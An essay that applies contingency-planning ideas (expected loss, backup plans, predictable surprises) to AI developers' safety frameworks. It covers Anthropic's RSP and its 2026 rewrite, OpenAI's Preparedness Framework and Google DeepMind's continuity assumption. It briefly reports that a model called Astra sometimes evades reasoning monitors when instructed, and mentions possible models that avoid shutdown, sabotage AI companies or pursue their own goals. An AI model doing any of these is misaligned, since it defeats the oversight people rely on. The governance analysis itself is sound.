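Organizations often don't know *p*, but they may not need an exact figure. The decision on the air freight depends only on whether the chance of a strike is above 10 percent. If every reasonable estimate lies between 1 and 6 percent, the company can forgo the air freight without settling which estimate is right.

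The decision is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose half the company's advisers say 2 percent and the other half say 30 percent, and there is no reason to trust one group more. The average is 16 percent, so the company should reserve the planes, or first spend a little money finding out which group is right. It could also compare what each mistake would cost. Reserving planes wastes $120,000 if there is no strike, while failing to reserve them costs $1.08 million if there is one, which is the $1.2 million in lost sales minus the $120,000 saved on the reservation.

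A skeptic can object that this reasoning has no limit, since a large enough imaginary loss will justify almost any expense. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $1 million, but at one in a million it is only $10,000. Hardly anybody has enough evidence to distinguish between two such small probabilities, yet the decision may depend on which one the planner chooses. A planner who wants to do nothing can also take advantage of this freedom. If the estimates run from 2 to 30 percent, somebody whose launch depends on cheap shipping can choose 2 percent and call the danger negligible.

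The calculation also changes when an organization could not recover from the loss. The larger company could absorb a $2 million loss as one bad year among many good ones. Suppose instead that a small firm is worth $5 million and would close if it lost $2 million in one season. Without reserved planes, it would lose the whole $5 million in a strike. With them, it would lose $800,000 and survive. Reserving planes would therefore avert a loss of $4.2 million. At the original 4 percent chance of a strike, that is worth $168,000, more than the $120,000 price, so the small firm should buy the protection even though the larger company was right to refuse it. If the small firm refuses every year for twenty years, the chance that a strike closes it is about 56 percent.

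Resilience is little help in such cases either, because an organization has to survive a mistake to learn from it. Some losses are permanent even when the organization survives. For example, an AI developer whose model weights are stolen cannot get every copy back.

### When a backup plan gets in the way

The calculation above assumes that preparing for a failure does not make it more likely. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, tested this by asking people to unscramble sentences, with a small reward for doing well. Before starting, some participants thought about what they could do if they missed the reward. In the first study, the reward was an energy bar, and these participants thought of other ways to find free food on campus.

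| Study | Participants | Reward | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | An energy bar | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| 2a | 119 | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| 2b | 368 | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 134 | $1 | 2.38 | 3.32 |

Shin and Milkman used extra groups to rule out other explanations. In study 2a, one group read about easy ways to save five minutes, in case this made the reward seem less valuable. They solved 7.18 sentences on average, almost as many as people who read nothing. In study 2b, another group listed ways to spend five spare minutes, in case thinking up ideas was tiring, and solved 7.12. In study 3, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, which statistically accounted for part of the drop in performance.

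The differences in the first three studies are only about 5 to 8 percent, and several of the comparisons barely pass the usual test of statistical significance, so independent replications would be valuable. FORRT's list of replicated studies from *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, the journal that published the paper, does not include it, though someone may have replicated it elsewhere. The nearest follow-up, Napolitano and Freund's *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, reports five mostly correlational studies. In a simulated negotiation with 204 people, having a backup plan did no harm by itself, but people who thought their backup plan was very useful did worse because they were more likely to abandon their original plan for it.

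A finding from a study involving energy bars may not apply to a heater company's supply of thermostats. Shin and Milkman limit their finding to goals that depend mainly on effort, and expect little harm where success depends on luck or on events outside a person's control. The dock strike is such an event, since the company's staff cannot prevent it by working harder.

The staff could perhaps make a late thermostat delivery less likely by pressing the supplier every week. Suppose a ruinous delay has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost $4 million, and a second factory costing $300,000 would prevent three-quarters of that loss. Without the second factory, the expected cost is $800,000. With it, the company pays $300,000 and still expects to lose $200,000, for a total of $500,000. If the staff press the supplier less because they have a backup, a delay becomes more likely, but the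 second factory still limits the damage. The company would be worse off with the backup only if the chance of a delay rose from 20 percent to more than 50 percent.

In Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success*, Shin and Milkman suggest reducing the problem by giving the backup plan to a separate team, and perhaps not telling the people working on the main goal. A person working alone can instead wait to make the backup plan until the main effort is over. Waiting would often be useless for an organization, because a second factory, for example, has to be ready before the first one fails.

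Schelling gave a different reason for having no way out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that giving up options can change what an opponent does. An army defending a riverbank may say it will fight to the end, but an enemy who can see a bridge behind it will doubt this. If the army burns the bridge, it can no longer retreat, and the enemy may decide that an attack isn't worth the losses. The army can therefore gain by destroying its own escape route, but if the enemy attacks anyway, the army is in far more trouble than if it had kept the bridge.

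Giving up an alternative to show commitment works only if the opponent can see the commitment and change course because of it, so it doesn't justify being unprepared for an earthquake or for factory delays caused by broken machines. Having an alternative can also make a threat stronger. For example, a buyer with a second supplier can more believably threaten to leave the first. And a general who burns a bridge has considered retreat and decided against it, whereas an unprepared organization may never have discussed the alternative.

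### Predictable surprises

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins accept that leaders cannot prepare for everything, but argue that some disasters were inexcusable. Their book *Predictable Surprises* (2004) defines a *predictable surprise* as an event that catches people unprepared even though they had all the information needed to anticipate it and its consequences. Their main examples are the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. They list six characteristics of predictable surprises, which the table below applies to the flood and the late thermostats.

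| Characteristic | Flood at the factory | Late thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders know of the problem and know it will not solve itself | They know a flood is possible | The purchasing staff know, but the leaders may not have asked |
| People in the organization see it getting worse | No | Yes, if late orders are becoming more common |
| Fixing it costs money now and pays off later | Yes | Yes |
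| The cost is certain, while the loss it would avoid is uncertain but probably much larger | Yes, though the loss is very unlikely | Yes |
| People prefer to leave things as they are | Perhaps | Yes, because retailers and the bank have relied on the date |
| A small group gains from inaction and works to protect it | No | Yes, if the managers who promised the date resist changing it |

What the staff knew, whether the evidence was getting worse, and who gained from doing nothing are more informative than the two rows about costs, which do not separate the cases because almost every precaution costs money now to avoid an uncertain loss later. The calculation is still necessary, because a worsening problem may be too small or too expensive to be worth fixing. If the chance of a delay has risen from 1 to 3 percent and the break-even point is 7.5 percent, the company can reasonably do nothing.

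The thermostat example also shows a gap in the list. Leaders who never ask about late orders can truthfully say they did not know about them, but the late delivery would still be an assumed-away scenario because the purchasing staff knew. A leader's ignorance is a weak defense if staff had learned not to raise the subject.

Hindsight bias can distort these criteria too, because after a disaster people overestimate how much the organization knew beforehand. An investigator can reduce the problem by relying on documents from before the event and by checking how many similar warnings the organization received about things that never happened. The investigator can also look for a dated calculation or an explicit decision to accept the risk, although neither is conclusive.

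TEPCO had known about the 15.7-meter estimate for more than two years before the Fukushima accident and had reasons to avoid admitting the danger, so its failure to take cheap precautions looks like a predictable surprise. Before the Brexit vote, ministers knew that Leave could win and thought their campaign would suffer if a plan leaked. Their failure to prepare for an exit also fits most of the criteria, though they had no steadily worsening problem to ignore.

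## The developers' case for their safety frameworks

Before the 2016 referendum, British ministers wrote no plan for the result they feared. AI developers can reply that they, by contrast, have named the abilities that worry them and published what they will do if a model turns out to have them. Many have also promised to stop work if they are not ready. Developers argue that a safety framework is a contingency plan, and that they need one because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear.

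OpenAI explains in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning what to do as each ability emerged. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it did not know how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but thought the next generation might. A company in that position cannot sensibly schedule its safeguards for a date, but it can tie them to a test result so that they are required whenever the ability arrives.

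The heater company's launch plan worked only if the thermostats came by mid-August. An if-then commitment has the advantage of containing no date that could turn out wrong, though the hiring and budgets behind it may well assume one.

### Anthropic's first policy

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic has revised it several times since, most thoroughly in February 2026, according to a version history that Longterm Wiki copied. The original is still the simplest example of how an if-then commitment works.

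Anthropic borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the microbes it handles. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter precautions than the one before. The policy covered catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

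| Level | The model's abilities | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No possible risk of catastrophe, as with a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Early signs of danger, such as information on biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
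| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Security that criminal and terrorist groups are unlikely to defeat, and no release until leading experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from the model |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define these before training an ASL-3 model | As for abilities |

Some precautions had to be ready before Anthropic released a model, and others before it trained one. Security had to be ready before training because a thief could misuse a model that Anthropic had never released.

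Suppose a new model was halfway through training when a test showed warning signs of ASL-3 abilities. If the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic could apply it and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, it would write a better test and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them.

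Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to take the required precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's scaling policy, which set no limit on how long a pause could last. Anthropic also acknowledged that the policy's higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because developers in 2023 generally had no way to show positively that a model was safe. The policy therefore allowed for the possibility that alignment research would arrive late, in which case Anthropic would wait for it.

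Anthropic also arranged some of the resources and authority that a contingency plan needs. It promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It made one staff member responsible for ensuring that the company kept its commitments and for reporting to the board every quarter. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with a separate body of trustees. But Anthropic did not say how much money would be available, so outsiders could not tell whether it would cover a pause of three months or two years.

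Anthropic also said it might substantially loosen the restrictions if someone, such as a rogue state, was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

### What a testing interval assumes

All of this depends on noticing the danger in time. Serious tests are too slow to run continuously, so Anthropic decided to test a model each time its *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing that training would have taken without any improvements in technique. A developer that doubles the computing and makes its methods twice as efficient has increased effective compute fourfold.

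Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer: a model that had only just triggered a warning would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the real threshold. Because the buffer is larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests, no model should be able to pass one test without a warning and become dangerous before the next.

For example, a model might first trigger a warning at 100 arbitrary units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. Anthropic tests it at 90 and finds nothing, then tests it again at 360 and gets a warning. The model is still some way below the danger threshold, so training can safely continue for a while as staff finish their analysis.

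If the dangerous ability develops faster than Anthropic expected, the warning still comes at 100 but the danger comes at 300.

| Effective compute | Danger at 600, as planned | Danger at 300, after a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Test gives no warning | Test gives no warning |
| 300 | No test due; model still safe | No test due; model becomes dangerous |
| 360 | Test gives a warning with 240 units to spare | Test gives a warning 60 units too late |

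The late warning is partly bad luck. If the tests had fallen at 50 and 200 instead, the one at 200 would have caught the problem. When the real buffer is only threefold and the first test could fall anywhere in a fourfold range, the chance that some test lands inside the buffer is log 3 ÷ log 4, or about 79 percent (counting equal multiples of compute as equally likely). If the buffer is fourfold or more, a test always lands inside it. The testing interval therefore depends on the load-bearing assumption that no dangerous ability will go from its first detectable signs to full strength within a fourfold increase in effective compute.

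A developer can protect itself against steeper jumps by testing more often. If Anthropic tested at every doubling, it would test this model at 90, 180 and 360, and get its warning at 180. That takes twice as many tests over the same range. Anthropic thought this might be worthwhile at higher levels, where a miss would do more harm.

A model can also gain abilities without more compute, for example when somebody connects it to better tools. Anthropic therefore planned a further round of tests every three months. It also counted a model as ASL-3 if additional post-training, at less than 1 percent of the original training cost, would give it ASL-3 abilities.

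More frequent testing does not help if the tests fail to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities. If it found that a released model was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

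OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

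OpenAI rated a model as high risk if it could help somebody with one introductory biology course make a biological weapon. If filters and refusal training reduced the risk to medium, OpenAI could sell access to the model. If they made no difference, it could keep training the model but not release it. It could not continue developing a model whose risk remained critical even with safeguards. OpenAI described its risk thresholds as speculative. It planned to run its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, and to forecast risks to give itself time to develop safeguards.

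The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing kinds of severe harm considerably more likely, and one with Critical capability could create new kinds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices to create known threats | Helps experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people |
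| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months |

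OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

The April 2025 version does not specify those Critical safeguards. In all three areas, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic had similarly postponed defining ASL-4, but with an earlier deadline, since it promised to do so before it trained a model at the level below.

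The High threshold for self-improvement is meant to give early warning of the Critical one. OpenAI wrote that it would need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reached Critical, and that it should have made significant progress on them when a model reached High. However, the only safeguard it required at High was stronger security, and it did not say how much safety research would be enough.

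Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

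### What OpenAI requires now

OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds in September 2026, when it designated its model Astra as the first with Critical capability, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), safeguards at this level must cover both the danger that criminals could use the model to attack critical systems and the danger that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorized. Such unauthorized actions can happen inside the company before any customer has access.

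For that reason, the rules also apply to OpenAI's own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's weights, tighter access limits, and monitoring of every task in which the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop the work. New models must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and only a restricted group gets access at first.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. On its publication, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but the new document commits the company to two practices that bear on assumptions. First, OpenAI allows a safety margin when it assesses a model, and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule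 this out. Second, it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is close to what Dewar asks of planners, provided that somebody then watches for them.

OpenAI now considers its own Preparedness Framework insufficient. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework. By late September, it wanted structured safety documentation before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation to a safety case, the detailed, evidence-backed argument that engineers in aviation or nuclear power make about a system's risks. The company was still working on a framework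 to turn the idea into rules.

### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Google DeepMind has been more explicit about its assumptions. In its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues list five background assumptions and explain how each affects their approach. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

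| Assumption | Consequence for safety work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using broadly the same methods | Researchers can concentrate on systems like today's |
| AI abilities need not stop at the human level | People will need help from AI to supervise more capable systems |
| Very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Safeguards should be quick to add to existing training methods |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research | AI may have to do some of the safety research as well |
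| Progress will be approximately continuous | Developers can test and correct their approach as they go |

*Approximate continuity* is the assumption that gradual increases in inputs, such as compute and research effort, will not produce large sudden jumps in general ability. Shah and colleagues accept that their approach would probably fail without it. If developers went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, a major unforeseen problem would very likely appear. Shah and colleagues rely on continuity because AI progress has not looked that abrupt so far.

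The record of language models partly supports this. As developers have used more compute, the models' average error in predicting text has fallen quite smoothly, and average scores across large collections of tasks have tended to rise steadily. A system that does something fairly well is also generally easier to build than one that does it superbly, so a mediocre version usually comes first and gives some warning.

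But the assumption of approximate continuity is about general ability, while capability thresholds concern particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software. If a model improves slowly at 99 kinds of task and suddenly masters the hundredth, its average score hardly changes, even if that last task is breaking into a power company's network. Approximate continuity could therefore hold even when a model jumps past a dangerous threshold.

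The assumption also does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, since they think AI could speed up its own development. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings a similar, modest gain in ability. If a doubling takes six months, a safety team has six months to prepare for the next gain. If automated research cuts this to one month, the gains are no larger, but the team has only one month to prepare for each. Tests at every doubling would still detect when a model reached the threshold, but the safeguards might not be ready by then.

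Shah and colleagues conclude from approximate continuity that their approach does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems. They can prepare for abilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful abilities until later. If each step is small, most of what developers learn from one model should still apply to the next, and they should have a chance to notice when something no longer does.

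Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers its own models, sets Critical Capability Levels for abilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a major update that September, with sharper definitions of these levels. It said it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level, as well as during ordinary development. This gives some protection against a sudden jump in capability, because some of the work begins before a test gives a warning. Assessments include a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's abilities, and an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas.

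### Why developers plan one level at a time

All three developers have put off some decisions about more powerful systems. Their best reason is that safeguards designed for a system nobody has seen may be the wrong ones. Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover existing microbes, which people can study before writing the rules, while its own higher levels described systems nobody had built. It guessed that ASL-4 would include models that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown in the real world, but warned that the final version would probably be very different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

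OpenAI's revisions show how quickly such plans can go out of date. In December 2023, persuasion was one of its four main areas of risk. By April 2025, the company had moved persuasion out of the framework and divided autonomy into three subjects. It had also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks from exploiting flaws in all software to exploiting them in many well-defended critical systems. A team that had spent 2024 building safeguards for the original Critical levels would have had to redo or discard some of that work.

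The safeguards have also changed. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra relies partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. When OpenAI wrote its first framework, it had not released any models trained to reason this way, so a detailed plan from that time could hardly have included this safeguard. The safeguard may not last. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor could, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

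A detailed plan for the wrong danger can also be worse than an admitted gap. Britain's influenza strategy was thorough, and it helped persuade ministers that the country was ready for a pandemic. If Anthropic had published fifty pages of ASL-4 safeguards in 2023, its staff might have trusted them in the same way.

But planning one level at a time works only if there is enough time between levels to design the next safeguards. If developers can do that only after studying a model at the current level, they cannot start early, and they must stop if they reach the next threshold before the safeguards are ready. Their argument therefore depends on whether they are willing and able to stop.

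The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of preparation. A developer may not be able to design the right monitoring system for a model it hasn't built yet, but it can set aside money for a twelve-month pause, decide who can order it, and agree with investors and customers on what would happen during the pause.

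## The critics' case against the frameworks

Critics accept that developers have named the dangers. But they argue that the frameworks cover in detail the capability level a developer expects to manage, and have little detail on the case where the strategy fails because the safeguards don't exist yet and rivals won't wait for them. OpenAI, for example, has postponed its safeguards for Critical capability.

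Some of the best evidence for this complaint comes from Anthropic. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0, dropped the promise to pause, and explained which of its hopes had not come true.

### What Anthropic had hoped for

Anthropic wanted its original policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to encourage other companies to do the same. It reports some success at both. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built programs called classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, and it activated the standard's safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

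Anthropic had also expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, which would have given it evidence to show governments and competitors. Instead, its models came close to thresholds and it could not tell whether they had crossed them. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes might still be little help to somebody trying to make a weapon, so passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials are also slow. If one takes eight months and a new model comes out every four, the results describe a model two generations old.

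Dewar wanted unambiguous signposts for this sort of reason. Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, which protects against a missed threshold. But it admits that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would see the dangers as models became more capable, and would step in. It says that policy instead shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

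This mattered because Anthropic had been counting on governments for the later safeguards. It had recognized that one company would probably find some of them difficult or impossible to implement alone, and hoped that by then it could coordinate with governments worldwide. Protecting model weights is one such safeguard. RAND's strictest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, and RAND describes it as "currently not possible". If a future safety level had required SL5, Anthropic would have had to pause until somebody made it possible.

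Anthropic had been removing parts of the policy for some time. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the original sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It removed the figure. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in March 2025 it also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it activated ASL-3, while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

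### What version 3.0 changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

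| When AI systems could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
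| Carry out serious sabotage, for example inside an AI company | Report on their abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that they will not |
| Dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that neither states, nor malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

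The two columns nearly match in the top row, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most in the bottom row, where Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". The table therefore supports the critics' description quite well.

Anthropic offers more information about what it is doing in place of the promise to pause. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In February it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for matching outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026.

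Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its separate body of trustees must approve the report.

Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the threshold for automated research, and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, board or trustees decide whether the public version omits too much. The reviewers see an almost complete copy and may publish their criticisms, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

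Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. The last row of this table is not in the policy and covers the cases that the other two rows leave out.

| When Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
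| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is close and cannot make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

(If a rival adopts a much better precaution at a similar cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.)

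The last row, a close race with at least one careless competitor, is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. Its safeguards would also be under the most pressure in that situation, and the policy does not commit the company to any particular action.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic narrowed that gap slightly in April. Version 3.1 states that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the trustees request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 limited the threshold for new weapons to models that could replace the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier. Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction it makes. It also requires the company to give the full report to at least 200 employees, rather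 than to all staff with regular clearance.

The threshold for automated research changed more than once. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic then specified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not in researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, two years' progress in one year would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

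Version 3.4 deals with a harder case, in which growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since threefold growth would take two years to reach ninefold. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than it used to be and might continue at that rate. This is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research before the threshold takes effect.

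### Broken promise or honest correction

Much of the anger in February was about how people had understood the old policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives several examples. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, meaning it could not give in to temptation later.

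Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise at any cost. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly breaking its word later. Both argue that people had relied on the promise, and that the next one will be worth less.

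The critics also have a point about timing. The old policy's lower threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had promised to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not simply skipped the work.

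Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, replies that nobody should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change only in its details. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he thinks companies know too little about future models to make binding promises wisely, and that the old policy gave staff a bad incentive to find that no model had crossed a threshold, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous pause.

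Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It also argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

The old policy's designers knew that rivals and governments might not follow. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky warned that responsible companies might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that case. The second version of Anthropic's policy had such a clause. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

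So the document did at least include the scenario. But the clause mainly released Anthropic from its promise. Its only means of limiting the danger was an appeal to a government that might not respond, which is too little to count as a contingency plan. It is fair to say that the document assumed away the most important problem, which was how to keep the risk acceptable if nobody else cooperated.

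The critics are less accurate when they say that Anthropic dropped the promise once the bad scenario had arrived. Governments had failed to act, but Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the other half of the scenario, in which it stops while careless rivals move ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. Mowshowitz also points out that the old escape clause applied only if a rival reached a threshold first or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross one.

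It is hard to tell whether the original mistake was sincere. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", which fits the view that planners get the odds wrong. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, says he never believed in the policy. The company also had something to gain from the promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Even people who mean to keep a promise can be tempted to make one that attracts staff now and requires nothing until a threshold is reached.

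### GovAI's analysis

Williams and Freund, who work with the research institute GovAI, take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the update at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

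The critics note that Anthropic has kept all its existing safeguards but changed how it will set future ones. It used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The critics also doubt that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report would alarm governments as much as pausing would. They add that other developers may cite Anthropic when weakening their own policies, without publishing anything in exchange.

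Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have committed to a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level. The argument about rivals does not justify these omissions, because Anthropic can fund safety research regardless of what other companies do, and doing so would cost much less than a pause.

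### Independent assessments

METR has done the most detailed outside reviews of Anthropic's new reports. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

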